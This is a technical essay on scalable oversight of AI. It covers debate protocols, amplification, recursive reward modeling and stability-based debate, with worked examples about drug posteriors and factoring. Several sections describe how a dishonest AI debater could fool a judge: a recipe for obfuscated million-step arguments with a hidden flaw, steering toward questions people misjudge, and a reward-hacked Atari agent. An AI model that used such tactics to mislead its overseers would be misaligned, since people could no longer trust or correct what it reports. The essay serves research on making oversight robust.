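A judge can sometimes check convergence with the help of a strong prover. The proofs use a test much like Arthur's with the unmarked cups. The judge secretly runs the chain for either a million steps or five billion, shows Bob only the final state, and asks him which it was. Short runs from Alice's starting point almost always end in the first group, while half of the long ones end in the second. Bob can therefore be right 3/4 of the time, which would be impossible if a million steps were enough. But a judge who can do the long runs could take her estimate from those. In harder cases, nobody has enough computing power to do them. Bhatnagar and colleagues mention chains for which nobody knows whether convergence takes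 1,000 steps or 2^50.

The debaters can agree on a better program, perhaps one that starts ten chains in different places and gives no answer if their results differ. The debate would then establish that the debaters carried out this check. If all ten chains started in the first group, the accepted answer would still be 0.99.

The UK AI Security Institute builds this distinction into its 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in this case doing research inside an AI company. The sketch compares debate with a process M that would take far too long to run, such as expanding every possible argument and counterargument and having a judge consider each one. The safety case then depends on two claims. The first is that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M, and the second is that M's outputs are mostly true. The debate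 theorems support the first claim. In the Markov chain example, M is the million-step run, and the second claim is false.

### Debaters that have to learn

The theorems so far show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training would find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* treats this gap as the central problem. It relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If the thesis is true, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

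The model consists of a long series of cases. In each one, a Proposer predicts an answer and debates it with a Responder, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters start out knowing only a set of rules that includes the judge's rule, and nobody ever tells them the true answer. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake even if the Proposer wins the debate.

The debate learning dimension is the maximum number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make. If it is 10, they make at most 10 mistakes, however long the series, and if it is infinite, no such limit exists. A system might therefore learn to answer correctly whether a posterior exceeds 1/2 for the networks that come up in drug trials, without having a method for arbitrary networks. However, the bound doesn't limit computing time, so the best learner may be infeasible to run.

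Opposition between the debaters can also get in the way of learning. A Responder that cares only about its worst-case number of defeats has no reason to prefer one strategy over another, because a Proposer with irrefutable arguments would beat them all, so it may as well concede every time. In one small example, this leaves a 1/4 chance that the Proposer starts with a wrong answer and nobody ever corrects it. The paper's remedy is to score the Responder on regret, which ignores debates it could not have won. In that example, the expected number of mistakes then falls to at most 1.5.

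Regret doesn't fully remove the problem. In another example, most cases have the same right answer, but the Proposer can only guess which argument will defend it, so in the worst case it loses half of its debates. A Proposer that never learns the remaining cases can match that worst-case score and still predict wrongly half the time, whereas two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake.

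### What the judge has to get right

All of these guarantees depend on the judge's answers to small questions. In the doubly-efficient model, human judgment defines what is correct, so the judge cannot be wrong about the step that Bob disputes. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, and suggested a majority vote of several judges. If each of 11 judges independently errs 20% of the time, the majority errs about 1% of the time. But if the question plays on a bias that misleads 80% of people, the majority errs about 99% of the time.

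UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from 2025, replaces the perfect judge with the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. It also lets Bob mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable and choose the answers to those himself. With unlimited debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any set of questions Bob could mark. To stop Bob from changing his mind during the debate, one version freezes a copy of him at the start. The copy decides which questions to mark, and the judge samples questions to check that it doesn't mark too many.

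The fraction of errors depends on which questions are counted. Debaters trained to win could steer towards questions that people get wrong, just as Alice could pick reports that the expert would misjudge. The error rate on the questions that come up in debates could then be close to 100%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think (2026)* describes a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

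A broad collection of questions also causes trouble for Alice, as a reader of the UK AISI post pointed out. Questions about one drug are a tiny fraction of all medical questions, so if ε refers to medicine as a whole, Bob could mark every question about the drug as unreliable and answer them all himself, and Alice could never win. The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with. The reply offered two partial methods. More experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the actual error rate.

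Mistaken feedback during training can do more damage in debate learning than in ordinary online learning, where the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong feedback. In debate learning, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times the debate learning dimension, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that this is unavoidable for some sets of rules. With a dimension of 10, 100 wrong verdicts could therefore cause 1,000 wrong predictions, up to a constant factor.

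In UK AISI's safety case sketch, a trained model would replace the human judge most of the time, so developers would have to limit both how often people are systematically wrong and how often the model departs from what people would say. Even accurate answers to small questions might not be enough. For example, Alice could use "liver damage" to mean an abnormal blood test in one subclaim and organ failure in another. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time could approve both, even though the argument is invalid. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and doesn't consider the overall argument that strong with current techniques.

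### The theorems compared

| Theorem | Debaters' power | Judge's task | Problems covered | What follows for an intractable posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Optimal play with unlimited computing power | Follow the debate and check one final step | PSPACE, including exact inference | The judge can decide whether it exceeds 1/2, but only if the debaters can compute it |
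| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | Unlimited | Read a number of bits proportional to log n | PSPACE/poly | The same, with very little reading |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023, fixed human answers | The honest debater does slightly more work than the computation itself; the liar is unlimited | Check one disputed step | Computations, or proposed solutions, that a person could check in full | The debate can verify a list of solutions or a feasible calculation, but not a count that nobody can carry out |
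| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023, varying human answers | The same, with work also growing as K² | Estimate one disputed probability from about K² answers, times a large constant | Computations that small changes in the answers barely affect | The debate can show that a sampler ran correctly, but not that its estimate is close |
| *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026 | The debaters learn the judge's rule from verdicts, with no limit on computing time | Give a verdict on every case | Sets of rules with a finite debate learning dimension | Mistakes over a long series of cases are limited, but no single hard case has a guarantee |

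## Amplification, reward modeling and flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate works when Alice can write out her whole argument and Bob can check all of it. Many arguments are too long. Amplification and recursive reward modeling handle them by giving the parts to trained models, so nobody has to see the whole. The regulator needs to know whether this helps her estimate a probability that nobody can compute.

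### Training on combined answers

In what Christiano and colleagues call iterated amplification, a model learns from answers that a person puts together with help from copies of the model. Nobody compares these answers with the truth at any point in training. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those, its copies can help the person with slightly harder ones, and so on. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data.

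In the experiments, a simple program replaced the person. The model learned five small computational tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

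One of the tasks is a small version of counting the solutions of a formula. A table gives each setting of six bits a value of −1, 0 or 1, and the model has to add up the values of all settings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either bit. The program replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, has the model compute the sum for each new pattern, and adds the two sums. If the table has a 1 for every setting that solves a formula and a 0 for the rest, the answer is the number of solutions that match the pattern. The largest pattern covers 64 settings.

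### Splitting a probability into smaller questions

Take a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, each of which depends only on the one before it. To find the probability that the last is true, the person asks a copy of the model for the probability that the 99th is true, and combines the reply with two table entries:

P(x100) = P(x100 | x99) × P(x99) + P(x100 | not x99) × P(not x99).

The question about x99 leads to one about x98, and so on back to x1. The calculation takes about 100 small steps, because the probability of x99 contains everything about the earlier variables that matters for x100.

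If every variable interacts with every other, no single number can summarise the earlier variables like this. The person can still ask what happens if x1 is true and what happens if it is false, but each case leaves 99 variables that are just as densely connected. Splitting on every variable gives up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Decomposition therefore takes little computation when the network has a convenient structure, such as low treewidth, but exact inference was already feasible for those networks.

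To succeed, training would have to produce a fast method for a #P-hard problem, even though the training loop never works through all the cases. Each round adds two answers from the current model, so about 300 rounds would be enough to reach formulas with 300 variables. After the last round, the model would have to count the solutions of such a formula in the time it takes to answer one question. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) makes the same point about chess. An ideal tree of people who each consult further people could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but a model trained by amplification could not, because each round of training helps only if some better algorithm can do the same work in less time.

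Nothing in the training loop would reveal the model's errors. Suppose it counts correctly for up to 40 variables, and after that, each round of training leaves its answers 1% below the combined answers it imitates. It matches its training data to within 1% each round, but after 260 more rounds its counts are 93% too low. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in one task, where accuracy fell slightly with each additional level because a deeper question needs several correct subanswers.

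### Evaluating an answer instead of producing it

In recursive reward modeling, trained agents help a person evaluate the next agent. This works if evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare the basic version to an NP problem. For example, a round trip that visits every town exactly once may be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed one. When a second agent helps with the evaluation, the task becomes finding a proposal that holds up whatever the helper says about it. Each further helper adds another such layer, and the layers correspond to levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Since nearly every mathematical statement can be written with a finite number of these layers, Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very general range of tasks.

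Exact posteriors probably need more than any fixed number of layers. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, research on oversight generally assumes that the problem lies within some level of this hierarchy, so that somebody can certify the AI's answer. But exact counting would solve every problem in the hierarchy, so if some fixed level were enough for counting, all the higher levels would add nothing, which most theorists doubt. Estimates are easier, as the hashing test showed.

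A posterior is also a single number, so it resembles the yes-or-no answers that Leike and colleagues concede are as hard to evaluate as to produce. Their remedy is to require an explanation, which works for a high posterior in a formula network because a few solutions are enough to explain it. But a posterior of 0 has no known short proof in general, and most theorists think that such proofs don't always exist, so the remedy doesn't work there.

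A regulator who can't check the number could still reward the explanation she finds most convincing, and the system would learn to write convincing explanations. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score that the reward model predicted kept rising while the agent's actual score collapsed.

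They also warn that if the helpers neglect some aspect of the result, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. For the drug, one helper could check the laboratory records, another the side effects and a third the description of the model. But no helper can check the hard part of the problem, which is adding up the probabilities of all the ways the evidence could have come about. Leike and colleagues call it "an important open question" whether the helpers' mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent.

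### A prior that people can judge

A system that got its figure of 0.8 from patterns in millions of records may be unable to explain it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained why such a figure is hard to defend in a debate. A debater could say that a rule of thumb worked well on the first half of its training data and on the second half, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But a reasonably efficient system will have discarded the information about how well the rule worked on each half.

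Paul Christiano proposed a way to make such knowledge open to inspection. Researchers have called it learning the prior and, later, imitative generalization. The aim is to write down what the data teach as a guide, Z, which might contain rules of thumb, scientific laws and background facts. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how probable each recorded outcome would be if Z were true. A search then looks for the guide with the highest value of

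log P(Z) + sum over all records of log P(outcome | record, Z).

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the denominator. People then use the best guide to make predictions about new cases, and a model learns to imitate those predictions. Nobody has to study more than one record at a time.

Barnes illustrated this with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, "a husky is a picture with snow in it" fits the data as well as "a husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and a neural network might learn either rule. Even people who know nothing about breeds find the second rule far more plausible, and P(Z) gives their opinion some weight. Similarly, a regulator could reject a guide that predicts liver damage from the layout of a hospital's forms.

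Barnes told Filan that no version yet seemed likely to work. The main difficulty is finding a format that people can understand and that computers can optimise as easily as a neural network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls the idea "characteristically ambitious" and notes that the original proposals left out much of the detail.

If the method did work, it would help with disputes over priors, because each system's assumptions would be in writing. Two systems that shared a guide could still disagree about what it implies for this drug, since working that out is itself an inference problem. A guide that captured everything a large model had learned would also be far too long to read. People would need debate or amplification to judge it, so any weakness in those techniques would carry over to this method.

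### Debates about physics

Experiments with human debaters exposed a weakness of this kind. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

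Early debates, in which the two sides simply took turns writing short statements, did not work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers changed the rules each time they found a new trick. *Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, lists the changes:

| What the dishonest debater did | What the researchers changed |
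|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides list their claims and objections, and the next round is about one of them |
| Used a phrase such as "the iceberg" in two senses | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, which doesn't know how the debate continued |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of its score |
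| Overstated probabilities that were already high | A scoring rule replaces the simple choice of a winner |

Nobody can copy a human debater, so one proposal was that a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that moment would answer instead.

The last change applies directly to disputes about probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic scoring rule instead penalizes each debater by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then loses 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one loses 0.18, because the dishonest debater receives a much larger penalty when the claim turns out to be false.

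Barnes and colleagues found no rule change that fixed one remaining problem, which is that a debater can make a dishonest argument whose flaw nobody can find. In their example, Barnes debated both sides of a question about water squirting out of two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

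### Arguments with a hidden flaw

*Debate update* calls these obfuscated arguments and sets out when they arise. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and:

- a small number of false steps is enough to make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that searching it at random is unlikely to turn one up;
- neither debater knows where the false steps are;
- the honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side would have been able to point out a flaw if there was one.

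The fourth condition is that an honest argument can be as long as an obfuscated one and depend as heavily on every step being right. The dishonest debater can then claim that it contains a flaw nobody can find, so the judge hears the same exchange whether or not the flaw exists. If she trusts every argument in which nobody has found an error, obfuscated arguments win, but if she rejects every long argument whose opponent insists on a hidden flaw, true claims lose.

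Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts two things: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She then defends each assertion the same way, using a new statement. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,048,576 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

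Distrusting arguments that look suspiciously long is a weak defence, because honest arguments can be long too. In the physics experiments, honest arguments already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on an individual step.

The experimental evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can produce such arguments. The researchers had constructed some, looked them over and concluded that people would get good at it with practice. When a reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. Number theory provides a clearer case, because the difficulty of finding the flaw there is well studied.

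### A factor that neither side can find

Let N be a 2048-bit product of two distinct primes, p and q, like the numbers used in RSA encryption. Let F be a formula that is true when two numbers greater than 1 multiply to N. In F's formula network, the random bits X encode the two numbers. F has two solutions, (p, q) and (q, p), so the posterior probability that A = 1 is 2/3. If N were prime, F would have no solutions and the posterior would be 0.

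Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors. Both debaters can therefore know that N has factors and that the posterior is not 0. If the maker of N has told them that it is a product of two distinct primes, they also know that the posterior is exactly 2/3, although neither can produce a solution.

Alice nevertheless claims that the posterior is 0. The smaller factor of N must be below 2^1024, so she picks a number m in that range and makes two claims:

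1. N has no factor below m.
2. N has no factor from m up to 2^1024.

She chooses m so that, as far as either debater can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side. Bob knows that one of the claims is false but not which. If he could always tell, he could find p by answering about 1,024 such questions, but no known method can factor a well-chosen number of this size in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. So he has to guess, and Alice splits the interval he picks in the same way. His chance of guessing right 1,024 times in a row is about one in 10^308. When a single number is left, the judge divides N by it, gets a remainder and decides for Alice, even though she doesn't know where her own argument was wrong.

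Bob would have won the counting debate in the previous section, because a debater with unlimited computing power always knows which half contains the error. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is about mistakes that nobody can detect. Here both debaters know there is a mistake, but the judge can act on it only if one of them can show her where it is.

Barnes and colleagues describe a similar case with counts. Suppose the debaters can count the solutions among a million settings exactly but can only estimate larger counts. A formula with 40 variables has about a million blocks of a million settings each. Both debaters know the total, perhaps because of a symmetry in the formula, and Alice claims a total that is 16 too high. She repeatedly splits the settings in half and keeps each claim close to her estimate for that part. If the estimates are good enough, only about 16 of the million blocks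 have a wrong count, and Bob's chance of reaching one of them by guessing is about 1 in 65,000.

Such a small lie matters only when the question is whether the count exceeds an exact threshold. If Alice overstated the number of solutions by a tenth of all the settings, she would have to give a wrong count for at least a tenth of the blocks, and Bob could soon find one by guessing.

### Showing the judge a better argument

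Bob could show the judge the primality test instead of attacking Alice's argument, since a number with no factors would be prime. A simple version relies on Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime and b is a whole number between 1 and N, then b^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For example, 2^90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, so 91 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. For a 2048-bit number, the judge's laptop needs a few thousand multiplications at most. If the remainder isn't 1, the judge knows that N has factors and that the posterior is at least 1/2.

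Alice can reply that the proof of Fermat's theorem contains a mistake she can't find. This reply is weak because the proof is short. The judge can check every line and see that finding a mistake would be far easier than factoring N, so if Alice can't point to one, there probably isn't one. *Debate update* accepts that the factoring example would therefore not really be a problem for debate.

Bob has no such answer if his knowledge won't fit into an argument that the judge can follow. Suppose he has learned from millions of patient records that a certain pattern in the blood is usually harmless. Alice presents a million-step argument that it shows liver damage. Bob is right to think that her argument contains a flaw, but his only reason is that the pattern is usually harmless, and to show that he would have to take the judge through the records. *Debate update* suggests that experts are justified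 in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

He could also try to convince the judge that Alice's argument is obfuscated. When a reader suggested this, Barnes called it the obvious next step but expected the reasons to be hard to justify in a debate. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave an example from mechanics, where someone who has solved many problems may be suspicious of an argument about forces because they know that arguments about energy are usually simpler. Barnes would not have had that intuition about quantum physics, and a judge with no training in physics would not have it even about mechanics.

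Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust roughly the conclusions in the class MA. These have a proof short enough to write out and check, possibly using some randomness. A list of solutions and the primality calculation are both such proofs. The judge can also trust an argument too long to check in full if its conclusion could be wrong only when the argument contained many flaws, because random checks would then probably find one.

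### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no Alice who splits questions badly on purpose, but the person may split them badly by accident. Suppose the person wants to know whether N has a factor and divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals, each equally likely to contain N's smaller factor. A copy of the model looks at each interval and answers that it is 99.9% sure the interval contains no factor. Each answer is reasonable, and 999 of the intervals do contain no factor.

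If the person accepts each answer as given, the combined answer is that N has no factor. If the person multiplies the probabilities as though the intervals were independent, they get a 37% chance that N has no factor, when the true chance is zero. To avoid the mistake, the person would have to know that one of the intervals must contain a factor, which is the answer to the original question. The model then trains on the wrong combined answer and uses it in later rounds. In recursive reward modeling, helpers could likewise approve every part of an explanation whose conclusion is false.

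Replying to a reader of *Debate update*, Barnes said that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Nobody can always tell a bad decomposition with a wrong answer from a good one with a right answer without working through the whole tree of subquestions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* likewise treats the problem as a weakness of many recursive methods, in which a dishonest party can split an easy question into intractable ones. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions a simple arithmetic claim that a debater reduces to discrete logarithms, another problem on which cryptography relies.

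The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires, among other things, a protocol without obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, calls such arguments a major obstacle for earlier work on provably correct protocols. It reports progress for questions that split into subquestions in a stable enough way.

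## Arguments that survive small errors in their steps

Barnes and Christiano concluded that even when an argument is too long to check, a judge can trust it if its conclusion could be wrong only when many of its steps were wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes this idea precise by defining an argument as stable if small errors in its subclaims can cause only a small error in its conclusion. Stability depends on the argument's structure, so a debater can often check for it without knowing which steps are false.

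### How far errors can spread

Suppose Alice splits a claim into q subclaims, and everyone accepts a rule for combining their answers, such as "the claim is true if more than half of the subclaims are". Let z be the list of correct answers and z′ a list that may contain errors. The split is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every ε above 0:

if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(rule(z′) ≠ rule(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

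If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε, so an argument with a smaller ρ is less sensitive to errors in its subclaims. When ρ is 4 and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

The condition must hold however the errors are related, even if they occur together in the pattern that does the most damage. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits only each subclaim's overall probability of error.

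Three arguments about the drug show how much ρ can vary:

- **60 of 90 studies find it safe, and the rule requires more than half.** The conclusion changes only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. The most damaging pattern is to make 15 of them wrong, chosen at random. Each of the 60 is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.
- **50 of 99 studies find it safe, under the same rule.** One wrong study is enough. If it is equally likely to be any of the 50, each is wrong with probability 1/50, so ρ is 50.
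- **The argument has q steps, and all of them must hold.** Again, one error is enough, and it could be in any of q places, so ρ is q. A proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000.

An argument has a large ρ when a small error in any one of many places could go unnoticed and still change the conclusion. A low ρ doesn't mean that there is plenty of evidence. If the conclusion depends on a single laboratory result, ρ is only 1, because the conclusion is wrong exactly when that result is, and an opponent would know to check it.

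### Finding the worst pattern of errors

The general method comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the answers to all of them, and to no others, reverses the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to this problem, where w_B is the weight given to block B:

maximise Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

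*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that this maximum equals the smallest ρ for which the split is stable. To hide errors best, a liar should choose each block with probability proportional to its weight.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a mirror image, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ to each subclaim instead of each block:

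minimise Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the subclaims in each sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

The dual weights describe the best way to search for errors. In the first example, every sensitive block contains at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies, so giving each favourable study a weight of 1/15 is enough, and the weights total 4. The 30 unfavourable studies get no weight, since mistakes in them could only mean Alice's case is stronger than she said. In the argument where all q steps must hold, every step needs a weight of 1.

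### A debate that samples the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the dual weights to decide which part of an argument to examine. Before the debate, the parties fix the combining rule, a maximum value for ρ and a depth d, which is the number of times Alice will split a claim. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the combining rule applied to these answers doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
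3. Bob works out ρ for this split from her answers. If it exceeds the maximum, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its dual weight. Alice then has to defend her answer to that subclaim by splitting it in turn.
5. After d splits, a person judges the one subclaim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d. To see why, suppose she is defending a false answer and has passed both checks. Some of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because the rule would otherwise have given the true conclusion. Reversing exactly the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. That block has a dual weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. She must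 then defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies at each of the d levels.

Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and d is 3. The full argument ends in 99³, or 970,299, small questions. One debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so 293 debates catch it with 99% probability. Each debate takes one human judgment, so the judge makes 293 judgments.

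Here Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong, whereas in the counting debate and the argument about the factors of N, he lost because he could not tell which half contained the error. The dependence is simple to understand for a rule as regular as a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule over 99 subclaims, the linear program could have close to 2^99 constraints.

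Alice needs to know much more than Bob. To be sure of winning with a true answer, she must be able to find sturdy splits and answer every subclaim in them correctly. The protocol therefore suits disputes in which one side knows the answer.

The paper proves that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. This is a worst-case guarantee, which means it holds for every question. Researchers first defined stability for another protocol, prover-estimator debate. That protocol guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy in it depends on Alice's strategy.

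The proof treats the person's verdict as correct by definition, but people sometimes make mistakes. If a person misjudges 1% of the final questions at random, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The judge would therefore have to ask several more people each question Alice loses on before deciding against her. This takes little extra effort if mistakes are rare and independent, but it doesn't help with mistakes that most people share.

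### Why no protocol can do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that this many answers are necessary, up to a constant factor. Suppose an argument has three levels, every split has a ρ of at least 4, and the final questions are all different. Even if Bob and the judge can see the whole tree of subclaims and question Alice as much as they like, they need at least 63 answers to the final questions to decide correctly 99% of the time.

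The proof resembles the earlier argument about 1,000 records, in which changing the expert's answer on record 417 made a true claim false. If Bob and the judge obtain m answers between them, there is always some set of final questions whose answers, if reversed, would reverse the conclusion, but the probability that they ask any of these questions is at most m/ρ^d. Bob and the judge would therefore usually notice no difference if the person's answers to just those questions were reversed. The exponent is d because sensitivity multiplies from one level to the next.

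The total of 63 includes any human answers that Bob predicts. Doubly-efficient debate requires a person to answer only one question, but Bob may have to predict all 970,299 answers to know which one to dispute.

The bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box. Sum-check avoids such limits only because the judge can see how the formula is built. The paper considers a similar approach implausible for human judgment, since it would essentially require someone to "read the code" behind that judgment. It suggests looking for weaker relaxations of the black-box assumption, or for protocols that make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

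The formal theorem also concerns one fixed tree of subclaims, and a different argument for the same conclusion may be less fragile. For example, searching 1,000 intervals for a factor of N is extremely fragile, but a primality test can determine whether N is prime with a short calculation.

### Checking a single AI system

Debate normally assumes that at least one of the two debaters is honest. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption for computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The vote with 60 favourable studies out of 90 has the same result after any 14 errors, so it is ε-robust for an ε of about 0.16. An ε-robust computation always has a ρ of at most about 1/ε.

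Their most economical protocol for such computations has three steps:

1. The AI system carries out the computation and records every question for a human, along with the answer it predicts. It sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
2. It uses a standard cryptographic protocol to prove that the recorded answers lead to the result it claims.
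3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, the system reveals them, and a person checks them.

If ε is 0.1, the person checks 20 answers. The result is correct as long as no more than 10% of the recorded answers are wrong. If more are wrong, the chance that all 20 look right is at most about 12%, and repeating the procedure lowers it. The number of answers the person checks doesn't depend on the length of the record.

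The protocol assumes that no feasible method can find two records with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are safe against a cheat with unlimited computing power, but the judge's computing time in those versions grows with the size of the computation.

Their protocol for databases works even if the computation isn't robust, provided that a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle. The system commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at a single random point. If any answer is wrong, the comparison almost certainly fails, just as a false count almost certainly fails in sum-check. Converting a database into this form spreads each entry's influence over nearly every point, so one question can cover all the entries. However, evaluating an ordinary database at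 such a point generally requires reading all of it.

With only one AI system, the judge has to specify the computation in advance, but in the sampling debate Alice can invent subclaims as she goes, as long as the rule for combining them is fixed. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which the judge has no description of the computation, such as when a system reports 0.8 because of patterns it learned from millions of patient records.

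### Repeating questions does not make a fragile argument stable

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) similarly propose supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide, based on John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. They note that a judge might be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent.

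Redundancy works well against random errors. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold, and each human answer is wrong 1% of the time, then using one answer per step will almost certainly leave an error somewhere. Using the majority of three independent answers per step reduces the chance of any wrong step to about 26%.

Taking the majority of three answers at each step doesn't protect against a liar who chooses where the errors go. Two wrong answers in the same step still overturn the conclusion, and in a 1,000-step argument the liar can hide them among 3,000 answers. Each answer needs a dual weight of 1/2, so ρ rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Brown-Cohen and Irving made their proposal before the definition of stability was corrected, and the corrected definition allows errors to coincide in this way.

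### Returning the system to an earlier state

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the digital fingerprint with the judge's ability to rewind an AI system, which she could not do to a person. If she controls the machine the system runs on, she can save its state and restore it later. The system then has no memory of anything that happened in between.

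The system first works out an encoded record of the whole computation, and the judge then saves the system's state. Each time she wants to read part of the record, she restores that state and asks only about that part. No answer can depend on her other questions, so the answers are as consistent as if the system had written them all down beforehand. In OpenAI's physics debates, a debater could similarly question an earlier copy of the opponent.

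After a one-time reading of the circuit that describes the computation, the judge's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The honest system's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest system with unlimited computing power, and it needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding cryptography an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve satisfiability. If those results hold, they also lead to a subexponential algorithm for a problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography relies.

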